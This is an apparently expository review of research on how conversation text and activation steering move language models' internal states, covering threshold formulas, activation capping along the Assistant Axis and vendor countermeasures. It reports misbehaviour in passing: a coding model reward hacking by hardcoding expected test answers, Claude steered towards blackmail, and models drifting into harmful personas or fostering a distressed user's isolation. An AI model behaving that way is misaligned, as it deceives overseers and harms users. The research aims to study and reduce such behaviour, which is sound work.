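For example, if C = (2, 2), B = (1, 0) and D = (1.5, −1), then x = −1, so the answer starts well. But B · D is 1.5 and B · B is 1, so each good phrase adds slightly to the pull of D. The formula gives n* = 2 × 2.72 ≈ 5.4, which means the answer turns bad after about five good phrases. If B · D were smaller than B · B, the answer would never turn bad.

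Johnson and Huo ran "Is the Earth flat?" through Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, and computed x at every layer. x started near zero, was briefly negative, and ended at 405 times its early size. For "What is the capital of France?" it grew only 25-fold.

These ratios are less impressive than they sound because the starting value is almost zero, so nearly any later value is a large multiple of it. Residual vectors also tend to get longer with depth, because each layer adds to them, and x is a product of two such vectors. The contrast with the France question is better evidence, but it relies on a single control question.

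Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), a Spanish news report on the *Patterns* paper, reports that the formula made 18 correct predictions out of 19 across seven models. The May preprint contains the same figure and shows that it leaves out two cases near the boundary. The full count was 19 out of 21. The 21 cases came from asking each model three loaded questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula had to predict only whether undesirable content would come immediately or later.

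Johnson and Huo compare their 90 percent with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. That is a weak baseline, because always guessing "immediately" would also beat a coin toss if most of the answers went wrong immediately. The 21 cases also aren't independent, since every model got the same three questions.

The choice of models also limits the study. They are versions of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia released between 2019 and 2023, and none was trained as an assistant. In a separate check against whole sentences, the formula's results did not match in 2 of 18 cases, both because of negation. "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" share most of their words, so their activations lie close together. For the same reason, the built-in "warning light" that the researchers hope to see in future phones might go off when a model denies a dangerous claim.

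Europa Press also describes a larger-scale test of order, in which the researchers put the same questions to the same models in two different orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. The role explanation also predicts this result, because a bad first answer becomes part of the text, where it is evidence that the speaker gives bad answers.

So far, the formula's timing has been tested directly only on how small, old models answer three loaded questions, which is a weak basis for forecasting what a current chatbot will do. The idea of a threshold is still useful, and a better-tested account also includes one.

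### Text as evidence, steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues propose that text and steering both change a model's belief in a concept. "Belief" here means only the concept's probability, which they measure from the model's answers. The concept can be a role, such as a narcissist, or a task, such as an unusual labelling scheme, so the account covers both kinds of inference.

Let c be the concept, c′ its absence and x the text (no longer the physicists' x). Bayes' rule gives the odds of c against c′ after the text, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

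$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, the log-odds before any text. The second is the evidence, which is positive if the text is more likely under c than under c′ and zero if it is equally likely under both.

To write a formula for the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues consider prompts of $N$ examples that all fit the concept. If each example counted equally, the evidence would be proportional to $N$. Earlier work had found diminishing returns that follow a power law, so they multiply $N$ by a discount of $N^{-\alpha}$. The evidence term is then $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count overall.

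Steering enters through the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that models encode concepts as directions. A logistic probe can then read the log-odds from an activation h as w · h + k, where w points along the concept's direction d. Adding m times d to the activation gives

$$w \cdot (h + m d) + k = (w \cdot h + k) + m\,(w \cdot d)$$

The log-odds rise by am, with a = w · d, and this amount is the same for every text. A constant added regardless of the evidence is equivalent to a different prior. With b for the original prior log-odds, the full model is

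$$z = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Text and steering therefore add up in log-odds. The concept becomes more likely than not when z passes zero, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b + a m}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

For example, let b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The model needs 36 examples to reach the threshold without steering, and a small push of m = 1 reduces that to 16. The table shows the effect of the same push at three points.

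| Examples in the prompt | z without push | Probability | z with push | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 25 | −1 | 27% | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% | 6 | 99.8% |

The push always adds 2 to the log-odds. With 0 or 100 examples, this changes the probability by less than 2 percentage points, because the curve is nearly flat there. With 25 examples, it changes the probability by 46 points, enough to flip the model's answer if the software always picks the likeliest one. A researcher who tested the push only on short prompts would have concluded that it was harmless.

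Text can supply the same push. Going from 25 examples to 49 also takes z from −1 to 1.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas that post-training suppresses: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model answered yes or no to whether it would say each one. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the rest, so a general tendency to agree would not help the model match it. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers, and the researchers steered the model with contrastive vectors at a range of strengths.

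They fitted a, b, γ and α to the average answers, leaving out some steering strengths each time, and then predicted the answers at those strengths. The predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which behaviour crossed over. This second figure is more informative, because many S-shaped curves would correlate well with probabilities that rise from near zero to near one. Besides Llama and personas, the researchers also tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a task with swapped sentiment labels.

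The held-out data differed only in steering strength, so the test doesn't show that the formula can predict the effect of a new kind of text. The effect on the log-odds was roughly linear for strengths between −3 and 3 for the three darker personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two, and the formula fails outside those ranges. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model.

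Lampinen and colleagues' results are a more serious problem for the formula. Their steering vector had opposite effects before and after the chakras script, but under the formula a vector always shifts the log-odds by the same amount. Perhaps additivity holds when the text consists of repeated examples of one behaviour and fails when a conversation changes what a direction tracks.

The account predicts that a harmless passage changes behaviour only if it is more likely under one concept than the other. A description of a library is about as likely in a chat with a narcissist as in any other chat, so it should have no effect on narcissism at any length. The fading-instructions explanation predicts the opposite. A passage could still carry a little evidence for some role or task, which would be enough to change behaviour if the model is near a threshold. This would explain why most harmless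 text has no noticeable effect but an occasional passage does.

The experiments don't show how much evidence an ordinary passage carries, because every prompt was full of direct examples of the target behaviour.

### Can any prompt reproduce a steered state?

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) shows that steering and text are not interchangeable inside the model, although the formula treats them as interchangeable in their effect on answers. The map from prompts to activations would be surjective if every point in activation space could be reached by some prompt. The question is whether any prompt can produce the activations that steering produces.

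A finite vocabulary and context window allow only finitely many prompts, so at a given layer, text can reach only finitely many points in a continuous space. Steering probably produces activations that no prompt can, but counting alone doesn't prove it, because researchers build steering vectors from the model's own activations. If the vector is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate", then adding it to the activation for "Hate" gives exactly the activation for "Love". The theorem for vectors built this way therefore requires each side of the subtraction to be an average over at least two prompts.

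For a steered prompt s and a candidate prompt s′, the proof considers the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights Θ:

$$g(\Theta) = \left\| F(s';\Theta) - \big(F(s;\Theta) + \lambda\, v(\Theta)\big) \right\|^2$$

Here F gives the activation for a prompt, and g is zero only if the candidate matches the steered state exactly. The rest of the argument follows Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that different prompts have different activations. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g is not zero. By the same reasoning as in that proof, the probability of a match in a trained model is then zero.

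They also consider a vector designed to make the prompted and steered states match at one token. The states at the next token will almost surely differ, so the prompt cannot match the steered model over a whole answer.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights from a continuous distribution, and arithmetic with unlimited precision. Computers round numbers, and two different states can round to the same values. The researchers found no matching states in a model whose weights were rounded to 4 bits, but the theorem doesn't cover rounding.

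The theorem also covers only exact matches, which is a bigger limitation. No other prompt can exactly reproduce the state after an ordinary prompt either, since even an extra comma changes it. The theorem would still hold if every steered state were extremely close to one that text can reach.

### How far from text are steered states?

Mishra and colleagues tested three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using steering vectors for refusal and for an "evil" persona. For each position in a prompt, they tried every token in the vocabulary and measured the distance between the resulting activation and the one they wanted to match. This search recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model.

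They then took the nearest token at each position anyway. In most cases this recovered the original prompt, even when the steering was strong, and the model answered it normally. The steered state was a displaced version of the original state, and no other prompt of the same length produced a state noticeably closer to it.

The researchers also tested longer prompts, putting up to 64 example exchanges with replies from the steered model before a question. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often behaved much as it did under steering. But its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples, and the distance grew with the number of examples. Automatic prompt rewriting, instructions to copy and a trained prefix of free vectors also failed to reproduce the steered activations.

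Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence that examples and steering achieve similar results by different means, and present it as an objection to the belief-updating account. But total distance is a poor measure for testing that account.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, steering moved h from (2, 1) to (3.2, 2.6) and raised its projection on v from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose a long prompt instead moves h to (5.6, 0.8). The projection is also 5.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 4.0, so a probe along v gives the same reading for both states. But the two states are 3 apart, while the original state was only 2 from the steered one. The text has the same effect along v but also changes other things, as 64 extra exchanges inevitably would. The belief-updating account requires only that the log-odds match, so it is compatible with this result. The experiment does refute the stronger idea that examples put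 the model into the same overall state as steering.

### Searching for text that acts like a vector

Akar's *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, looks for the closest text it can find rather than requiring an exact match. One of its tasks is to make a model answer in German.

Akar built the vector by contrasting German questions and answers with their English counterparts and averaging the differences, at four layers in each model. The models were small ones from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 4 billion parameters. The next step was to add the vector at fixed positions between the user's message and the reply and record the resulting activations as a target. An algorithm then searched for a suffix to the user's message that would produce similar activations without steering. It minimised

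$$L(\text{suffix}) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \left\| h_{\ell,i}(\text{suffix}) - h_{\ell,i}^{\text{target}} \right\|^2$$

over the chosen layers ℓ and positions i. At each step, gradients suggested promising replacement tokens, the algorithm tried a batch of single-token changes, and it kept the best one. The loss never had to reach zero.

For German, the suffix reproduced the steering vector's behaviour almost perfectly and transferred well to new prompts and other models. Because a point in one model's activation space has no meaning in another's, a suffix that works in both probably contains content that both models respond to, such as German words or something close to an instruction.

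Matching activations was enough to find text that makes a chatbot answer in German, without specifying any words that the answer should contain. The existence of such text is unsurprising, since users can simply ask for German. Akar reports that the loss depends on the concept, so German may be an unusually easy case.

These results are compatible with Mishra and colleagues' theorem. The model's last step reduces several thousand numbers to one token, so a huge number of states lead to the same answer. Text can therefore reproduce a behaviour without reproducing the activation that caused it under steering.

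A suffix and a steering vector that both make a model answer in German could still differ in their side effects, such as how accurate its answers are or how readily it flatters the user. A test that checks only for German wouldn't detect those differences.

### What follows for people who can only type

A steering experiment can show that a model is able to produce a behaviour and that a particular direction influences it, but not that any text moves the model that far. In the numerical example, steering at m = 3 adds 6 to the log-odds, as much as 36 examples that all fit the concept. A harmless passage might add a tiny fraction of that. Anthropic's researchers made Claude more likely to blackmail by steering it towards "desperate", but the resulting rate was not an estimate of what a user's distressed message would do.

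A model that withstands steering isn't necessarily safe from text. A conversation can shift a model's internal state along many directions at once, including ones nobody has thought to steer along, and it can change what a given vector does. Steering also doesn't measure how likely a user is to come across a particular text by accident. Akar's search needed the model's weights to find its suffix, though anyone could type it afterwards.

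A failed search for text that does what steering does is also weak evidence that no such text exists. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so the failure shows only that one search method didn't work.

Steering experiments would be more informative about ordinary users if researchers first measured how far real conversations move a model's activations along the steering direction, then steered only within that range. If behaviour hardly changes within that range, shifts of that size along that direction are probably not a concern for the tasks tested. If it changes a lot, the next step is to test whether the same shift has the same effect when text causes it.

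### Testing whether the shift causes the behaviour

Suppose that a coding assistant misses 10 percent of bugs after a control passage and 16 percent after a soothing one, and that the soothing passage also raises the projection on some direction v. The decisive experiment leaves the soothing passage in the prompt and returns only the projection to its control value:

$$h' = h_{\text{text}} - \left(h_{\text{text}} \cdot v - p_{\text{control}}\right) v$$

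Here v has length one and $p_{\text{control}}$ is the projection after the control passage. If the passage has moved the activation to (5.6, 0.8) and the control value is 2.0, the correction subtracts 2v and gives (4.4, −0.8). The projection on v now matches the control value, and the component at right angles to v is still 4.0, so the correction preserves the passage's other changes at that point.

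If the model now misses 11 percent of bugs, five of the six extra percentage points depended on the shift along v. If it still misses 16 percent, the shift was probably a by-product, and the passage affects bug-finding in some other way.

Later layers can reintroduce the shift by attending to the passage's tokens, so correcting it at one layer may fail even if the direction matters. Researchers would have to repeat the correction at later layers, with a direction fitted to each, and at every token the model generates.

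They would also need to correct the activations by the same amount along random directions. Any such edit creates a state that no prompt produces, and the disturbance alone might change how many bugs the model misses. The direction should come from texts other than the two passages. Otherwise it may only separate those passages, as the direction in the Gemma-3-12B experiment may have done.

The reverse experiment keeps the control passage and raises the projection to the level that the soothing passage produced. If the model then misses 16 percent of bugs, the shift is enough to cause the problem without the soothing text. This experiment is ordinary steering with a strength taken from real text. That result alone would not show whether the text works the same way, because different causes can produce the same error rate.

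Among the studies of conversations, Lu and colleagues' work comes closest to the decisive experiment. They replayed conversations with activation capping, but the harmful replies were part of the same conversations that had caused the shift. The equivalent experiment for harmless text would measure errors on an unrelated task, such as finding bugs.

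## Can the internal state be held in place, and at what cost?

If a conversation can move a model away from its default character, one remedy is to push the activations back while the model runs. A constant steering vector is a crude way to do this because it also shifts activations that were fine. Activation capping changes an activation only when its projection leaves a set range. Lu and colleagues developed it for the Assistant Axis and found that it greatly reduced harmful answers with no measured loss of ability. The reduction in harmful answers looks real, but the evidence that capping preserves ability is much weaker.

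### One correction, step by step

Let h be an activation, v the Assistant Axis scaled to length one and pointing towards the default assistant, and τ the threshold. At each capped layer, the software applies

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on v, and the arrow means the result replaces h. If the projection is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. If it is below τ, the minimum is the shortfall as a negative number, and subtracting it raises the projection to exactly τ.

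In the two-dimensional example, h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so the projection is 2.0. With τ = 3, the minimum is −1 and the new activation is

$$(2, 1) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 1.8)$$

which has a projection of 3.0. The component at right angles to v is still 1.0, so the correction keeps whatever other information the activation held. An activation of (3.2, 2.6) has a projection of 4.0, and the rule leaves it alone. Despite the name, this "cap" is a minimum. Replacing min with max in the formula gives an upper limit instead.

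Unlike a fixed vector, the correction grows with the distance from the threshold, so a projection of 0 would rise by 3.

Lu and colleagues applied the rule at every token, including the user's. They saw useful effects only when they capped several neighbouring layers at once, each with its own axis, probably because later layers can otherwise bring the shift back. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

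To set τ, they took the projections of 912,000 answers that the models gave as the default assistant or in other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and chose the 25th. They seem to count from the assistant end of the axis, since they call the 1st percentile stricter than the 25th. If so, about a quarter of these answers were more assistant-like than the threshold.

### Fewer harmful answers

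The main test used 1,100 adversarial role prompts, with another language model judging whether each answer was harmful. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, or roughly 50 percent according to Anthropic's summary of the research. In an earlier test with prompts from the same collection, uncapped models gave harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time. A relative cut of 60 percent would still leave about 26 to 35 percent of answers harmful. When the models got the harmful questions without the role prompts, the rate was only 0.5 to 4.5 percent.

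Lu and colleagues tested whether holding the internal state in place lowered performance on four benchmarks: IFEval (541 problems on following precise instructions), MMLU Pro (1,400 general knowledge questions), GSM8k (1,000 arithmetic word problems) and EQ-Bench (171 questions on emotional intelligence). They found no overall loss, and some settings slightly improved some scores.

They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, using the same user messages with the cap on. In one, a simulated user tells Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdraws from everyone else. Qwen originally promised to stay with the user forever and never suggested talking to anyone else. With the cap, it still offered support but encouraged contact with other people. Llama had endorsed a user's plans without the cap, but recognised the user's serious distress with it. In the insider-trading conversation,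 capped Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

These replays link the shift to the harmful replies, but they are weaker evidence about how a whole conversation would go, because the simulated users wrote their messages in response to the uncapped model. A user who got a cautious reply on the third turn might have written something different on the fourth. Lu and colleagues found that the fixed messages didn't disrupt the conversations much. They don't claim that the capped replies are the best way to respond to a user at risk.

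### Choosing and testing on the same questions

Lu and colleagues tested layer ranges of three widths at several depths, with four thresholds, in each model. For each setting they plotted the reduction in harmful answers against the summed change on the four benchmarks, then picked the setting with the best trade-off. The main results come from the same prompts and benchmarks, and they describe no separate set of questions for confirming the choice.

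This procedure tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is. Suppose that 20 settings each truly lower the score by 1 point, and that each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best-looking setting will appear to raise the score by about 0.9 points. The actual bias is probably smaller because all the settings were tested on the same questions, so they share some of their error. Adding up the benchmark scores can also hide a loss in arithmetic behind a gain in following instructions.

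In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran the check that is missing here, but on ordinary steering with a fixed vector. Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, for 56 cases in total. For each case, Raj looked for the strength that changed behaviour most while keeping losses on three benchmarks within a limit, then tested that strength, unchanged, on new questions.

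| Allowed loss on each benchmark | Cases with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

To pass, a setting had to keep its behavioural effect and stay within the limit on benchmark losses. The behavioural effects were almost the same on both sets of questions, with an average gain of 0.125 on the first and 0.124 on the second. At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect, so nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks. Some of these failures may reflect the strict pass rule rather than real damage. A setting passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval stayed within the limit, which is hard to achieve when the limit is 1 point.

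Raj then tested the settings from the 3-point limit on GSM8k, which had not been used to choose them. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, more than three times the limit. However, the test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically significant in only 14 of the 56 cases.

*Persona Dosing* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. It set its steering strengths using ten questions, on which the answers had to score at least 75 for coherence. On ten new questions, its method kept its advantage in expressing the intended traits, but average coherence stayed above 75 for only one of three traits in Llama and two in Qwen, compared with all three in Gemma.

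Neither study tested capping, which should do less damage than adding a vector everywhere, and Lu and colleagues included GSM8k among their benchmarks. Still, both studies suggest that a steering setting's benefit is easier to reproduce than its apparent harmlessness.

Scores also depend on the serving software. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues report that scores were consistently 2 to 3 percent lower when they switched from the Transformers library to vLLM, a faster program for running models. Capping also appeared to lower scores more in the vLLM runs, especially in Qwen, although those runs used a slightly different axis. A 2 to 3 percent difference could easily hide a small drop caused by capping, so a company would have to measure capping's effect in its own serving software.

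### A threshold in the middle of the normal range

Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch method that intervenes only when activations drift beyond the normal range. The chosen threshold doesn't fit that description very well. Lu and colleagues report that it is close to the average projection of default assistant answers. If ordinary answers are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the threshold, where capping intervenes.

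If the projections of ordinary tokens follow a bell curve with mean τ and standard deviation 1, the cap changes half of them, by 0.8 on average, and raises the overall mean by 0.4. A threshold two standard deviations lower would change about 2 percent of them and raise the mean by less than 0.01. The setting Lu and colleagues chose therefore acts partly like constant steering towards the assistant, even in a conversation where nothing has gone wrong.

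This may be harmless, and it could even explain the slight improvements on some benchmarks. But the cap may also pull the model back whenever it is a little more playful or personal than its average. To judge how little the cap interferes, we would want to know what share of ordinary tokens it alters and by how much.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a similar minimum differently, to keep a steered model describing a concept in coherent English instead of acting it out. It records the range of values for each kind of output and sets the minimum midway between the edges of the two ranges. If the ranges barely overlap, this leaves most ordinary activations unchanged. The Assistant Axis may not allow such a clear division, because characters lie all along it.

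### Capping in long coding tasks

The four benchmarks consist of short tasks, so they can't show whether small corrections add up over hours of work. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used capping in much longer tasks in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They wanted to stop Qwen3.5-27B from reward hacking, which here means cheating to pass a programming test instead of solving the problem. They gave the model problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into its code. In the recordings they used to build their vectors, the model worked for up to 120 turns and produced roughly 80,000 tokens per task.

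To find a direction, they compared the activations for sentences in which the model moved towards cheating with those for sentences in which it declined to. They then capped the projection onto that direction at layer 35 while the model reasoned. Cheating fell from 27 percent to 3 percent or lower. The model solved 75 percent of normal problems without the cap, and capping didn't change that significantly. So capping can work in long tasks and in a reasoning model, neither of which Lu and colleagues tested, and here capping a single layer was enough.

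But other methods did at least as well. When Meek and colleagues added a fixed vector found by optimisation, the cheating stopped and the model solved 82 percent of the normal problems. Putting written rules against cheating in the prompt cut the cheating rate to 2 percent, though Meek and colleagues expect such rules to weaken in very long sessions, when software summarises the earlier text. They also tried setting a minimum, the type of cap that Lu and colleagues used, along a direction for reasoning that refers to the rules, but this tended to work less well.

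So a method that acts only when needed isn't necessarily better than a well-chosen constant vector. The study covers one model and one main set of tasks, and the cap applied to a narrow direction for cheating. A cap on the Assistant Axis affects the model's whole character, so it could well have side effects that the cheating cap doesn't.

### Stories, roles and warmth

A model could keep its scores on all four benchmarks and still become less pleasant to talk to. EQ-Bench comes closest to measuring this, but it has the model rate the emotions of characters in a dialogue rather than comfort someone. None of the four tests includes writing a story or staying in character for an hour.

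The axis itself gives some reason to expect that holding a model near the assistant end will make it harder for the model to play other characters. The cap applies equally to a villain that a novelist has asked for and one that somebody is using to get harmful advice. The traits "dramatic", "enigmatic" and "subversive" also lie towards the end that the cap restricts, and a good story may need all three.

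Lu and colleagues also steered base models and had them complete phrases such as "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the assistant end, both Gemma and Llama used more words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful", but Llama used fewer words like "creative" and "curious", and Gemma used fewer like "energetic" and "enthusiastic". This suggests that a capped model might stay kind while becoming less lively or imaginative. The evidence is weak because it comes from self-descriptions by base models under constant steering.

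An intervention against unwanted role-play might also make the model worse at writing ordinary stories, even when nobody assigns it a character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) altered individual features to shift a model between its assistant and role-play states. Its results suggest that the difference between these states depends partly on the same mechanisms as the difference between the assistant and a story.

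Meek and colleagues found something similar with their cheating direction. They had the model write short stories in which the protagonist is asked a direct question and would be worse off for answering honestly. Steering towards cheating made more protagonists lie, and steering away from it made more tell the truth, although the second effect was smaller. They used constant steering and only six story prompts, but a vector meant to make a coding agent honest also changed how fictional people behave, which many users would consider a defect.

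Multiple-choice results are also a poor guide to free writing. One of Raj's vectors raised refusal when the model had to choose between two answers, but it had no useful effect on written replies, where the average refusal score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with it. In 12 of 288 sets of written replies, at least one reply hit the 4,096-token limit without finishing. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1, and a two-option test would not have revealed the problem.

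### When a direction changes its meaning

Capping assumes that a low projection means the same thing in every context, but it may not. Lampinen and colleagues found that a steering vector could have opposite effects before and after a long conversation.

The Assistant Axis may even measure something different during the user's turns than during the model's. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) replayed a conversation from Lu and colleagues' study in which Qwen 3 32B takes on a persona called Aura, and applied the cap only to tokens the model wrote. The cap kept the projection near the assistant end during the model's turns, as intended, but changed it little during the user's turns. The paper suggests that the axis tracks the user while the model processes the user's words.

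If that is right, capping every token also changes how the model represents the user, and might weaken the information the model needs to recognise distress. Capping only the model's own tokens avoids this risk, and in this one conversation it was enough to keep the projection in place.

The normal range of projections can also change between contexts, even if the direction keeps its meaning. When Meek and colleagues moved their vectors from coding to natural-language tasks, the projections had a different distribution, so they set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new thresholds. Suppose ordinary answers have an average projection of 3 in coding but only 1 in poetry, because the direction also picks up some of the subject matter. A minimum of 3 would then add about 2 to the projection of nearly every token in a poem, acting as a strong constant steering vector. In a context where ordinary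 answers average 5, the same minimum would not correct a drop to 3.5.

Restoring the projection may also fail to restore the behaviour. After a long coding session, *ContextEcho* steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis until its projection moved back towards the assistant end, but the judge then rated its answers as less assistant-like, by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 3. The test used constant steering at one layer, with only four strengths (one of them zero) and no check that the text stayed coherent. Lu and colleagues had needed several layers, so the result doesn't refute capping, but it does show that a healthy projection doesn't guarantee healthy behaviour.

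The anchoring message from the same study worked better on nearly all the models measured. It consists of two scripted exchanges, one reminding the model of its identity and one demonstrating the desired format. Its effect didn't fade over the stretches tested. Results with placebo texts suggest that much of the effect was a general reset of tone and had little to do with the reminder of identity.

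### Steering only when a detector responds

Capping uses one direction both to decide when to act and to choose which way to push. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the two decisions. Their method, DSAS, computes a number g between 0 and 1 for each token and uses it to mix the original activation with a steered one:

$$h' = (1-g)\,h + g\,T(h)$$

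T can be almost any steering method. If T adds 2v to the activation (2, 1), the fully steered activation is (3.2, 2.6). With g = 0.1, the result is (2.12, 1.16), which is close to the original. With g = 0.9, it is (3.08, 2.44), which is close to the fully steered activation.

The value of g comes from a logistic classifier at each layer. The researchers train it on texts that show the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic language, and on neutral control texts that steering should not change. Because nobody has labelled which words make a text toxic, they train the classifier on activations averaged over each text, then apply it to single tokens. Running the classifier adds very little computation.

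DSAS gave a better trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping performance than the same steering methods applied uniformly. It also did better than several earlier conditional methods, including CAST, which makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to steer, and MERA, which adjusts the steering strength according to how far an activation lies from a classifier's boundary.

This approach is attractive for persona drift because developers could include wanted role-play and fiction in the control texts. The classifier might then learn not to steer the model when it writes a novelist's villain, a distinction that a threshold on the Assistant Axis can't make. But this depends on the quality of the examples. If the classifier can't separate the two kinds of text, g stays near 0.5 and every token gets half-strength steering, so the researchers suggest skipping layers where the classifier performs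 badly. Their results cover toxicity and image generation, and a long emotional conversation would be a harder test.

Developers can also limit where steering acts. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steers a few attention heads that affect the model's style. This generally caused smaller losses than broader steering on MMLU, IFEval and a measure of how well the model predicts text. When the aim was to amplify harmful traits, however, broader steering sometimes reduced MMLU and IFEval scores less.

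### Building steadiness into the weights

All these methods need someone to intervene each time the model runs. The alternative is to change the training so that the weights produce a steadier character on their own.

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, adds a bad trait's vector v to the model's activations during training so that the weights don't learn the trait. Suppose a model starts with a projection of 2 on the sycophancy direction and would reproduce its training examples best with a projection of 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until they raise the projection by 3. If the developers add 3v during training, the weights need to change little, and the projection should return to about 2 when the developers remove the vector.

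MMLU scores barely fell, but MMLU doesn't measure warmth or style. Preventative steering also addresses a different problem from capping. It stops the training data from teaching the model a trait, but it doesn't prevent a later conversation from bringing that trait out. Developers also have to know in advance which trait to guard against. Lu and colleagues suggest exploring preventative steering in future work as a way to stabilise the assistant character.

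Training directly for a stable character would avoid the need for a vector, but stability has to be measured alongside flexibility, because a model that ignored every request to play a character would be stable but useless for fiction. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) therefore scores models both on how little their performance varies across assigned personas and on how well they stay in character. Larger models within a family were generally more stable, but the test varied the persona in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether they would also hold their default character through a long conversation.

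Some companies may already have trained models that mostly keep their default tone. *ContextEcho* tested three new commercial models in September 2026 by asking them personal questions after real coding sessions and after filler text of the same length. On the scale from 0 to 3, the coding sessions lowered the assistant rating by 0.01 for GPT-6, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1.20 for Claude Opus 5. Long technical sessions therefore don't have to change a model's tone, although two models from the same company can differ greatly.

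Outsiders don't know which part of the training caused these differences, or what GPT-6 may have lost in exchange. A low figure isn't necessarily better, because the rating counts naming a favourite programming language, instead of claiming no preferences, as drift, and some developers may want their models to name one.

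## What have vendors changed in deployed products?

Vendors have shortened conversations, added reminders to them, sent sensitive messages to other models, screened requests with probes and retrained the models. Most of these measures change the text, the weights or the surrounding software rather than editing activations. Anthropic named steering vectors as a possible method in one product, Claude Fable 5, but the aim was to limit what the model could do, not to make it more stable.

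What happens to the internal state depends on where a measure acts:

| Measure | Example | Effect on the internal state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length limit | Bing, February 2023 | The next chat starts without the old text |
| Reminder | Claude, 2025 | Extra text shifts it |
| Routing | ChatGPT, September 2025 | Another model computes its own from the same conversation |
| Filter or probe | Claude and Gemini, 2026 | None, but the service may block the answer |
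| Retraining | GPT-5, October 2025 | New weights compute a different one from the same text |
| Steering | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A vector changes it directly |

### Shorter conversations

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers on 7 February 2023. Within days, people were posting long chats in which it turned hostile or declared its love for the user, most famously in a two-hour conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose. On 15 February, Microsoft warned that after 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or that users could provoke it into an unintended tone. Two days later, it limited users to five turns per chat and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply, because very long chats could confuse the underlying model, it said.

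According to Microsoft, most people found their answer within five turns, and only about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages. Many users were still unhappy, and some complained that Microsoft had lobotomised the chatbot. Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per chat and 60 per day on 21 February, and by June it allowed 30 turns per chat.

A limit on conversation length prevents any influence that takes many turns to build up. It does little against a message that works immediately, such as the one that made Qwen act as an insider-trading broker at the start of Lu and colleagues' conversation. It also cuts off long chats in which nothing has gone wrong.

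ChatGPT has no such hard stop, but in August 2025 OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI presented these as a way to help people control their time, not as a fix for the model.

### Reminders and system prompts

A vendor can also let the conversation continue and add text to it. In 2025, Anthropic began attaching a reminder to users' messages in long Claude chats. In the system prompt it published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, Anthropic explained that Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations, which is the fading-instructions explanation.

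Copies of the reminder that users posted contain instructions to skip flattery, avoid emojis unless the user asks for them, and look out for signs of mania or psychosis. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald complains that Claude suddenly turned from a collaborator into a critic. Fitzgerald wanted safety mechanisms to stay invisible and thought it a serious mistake to let users see this one at work.

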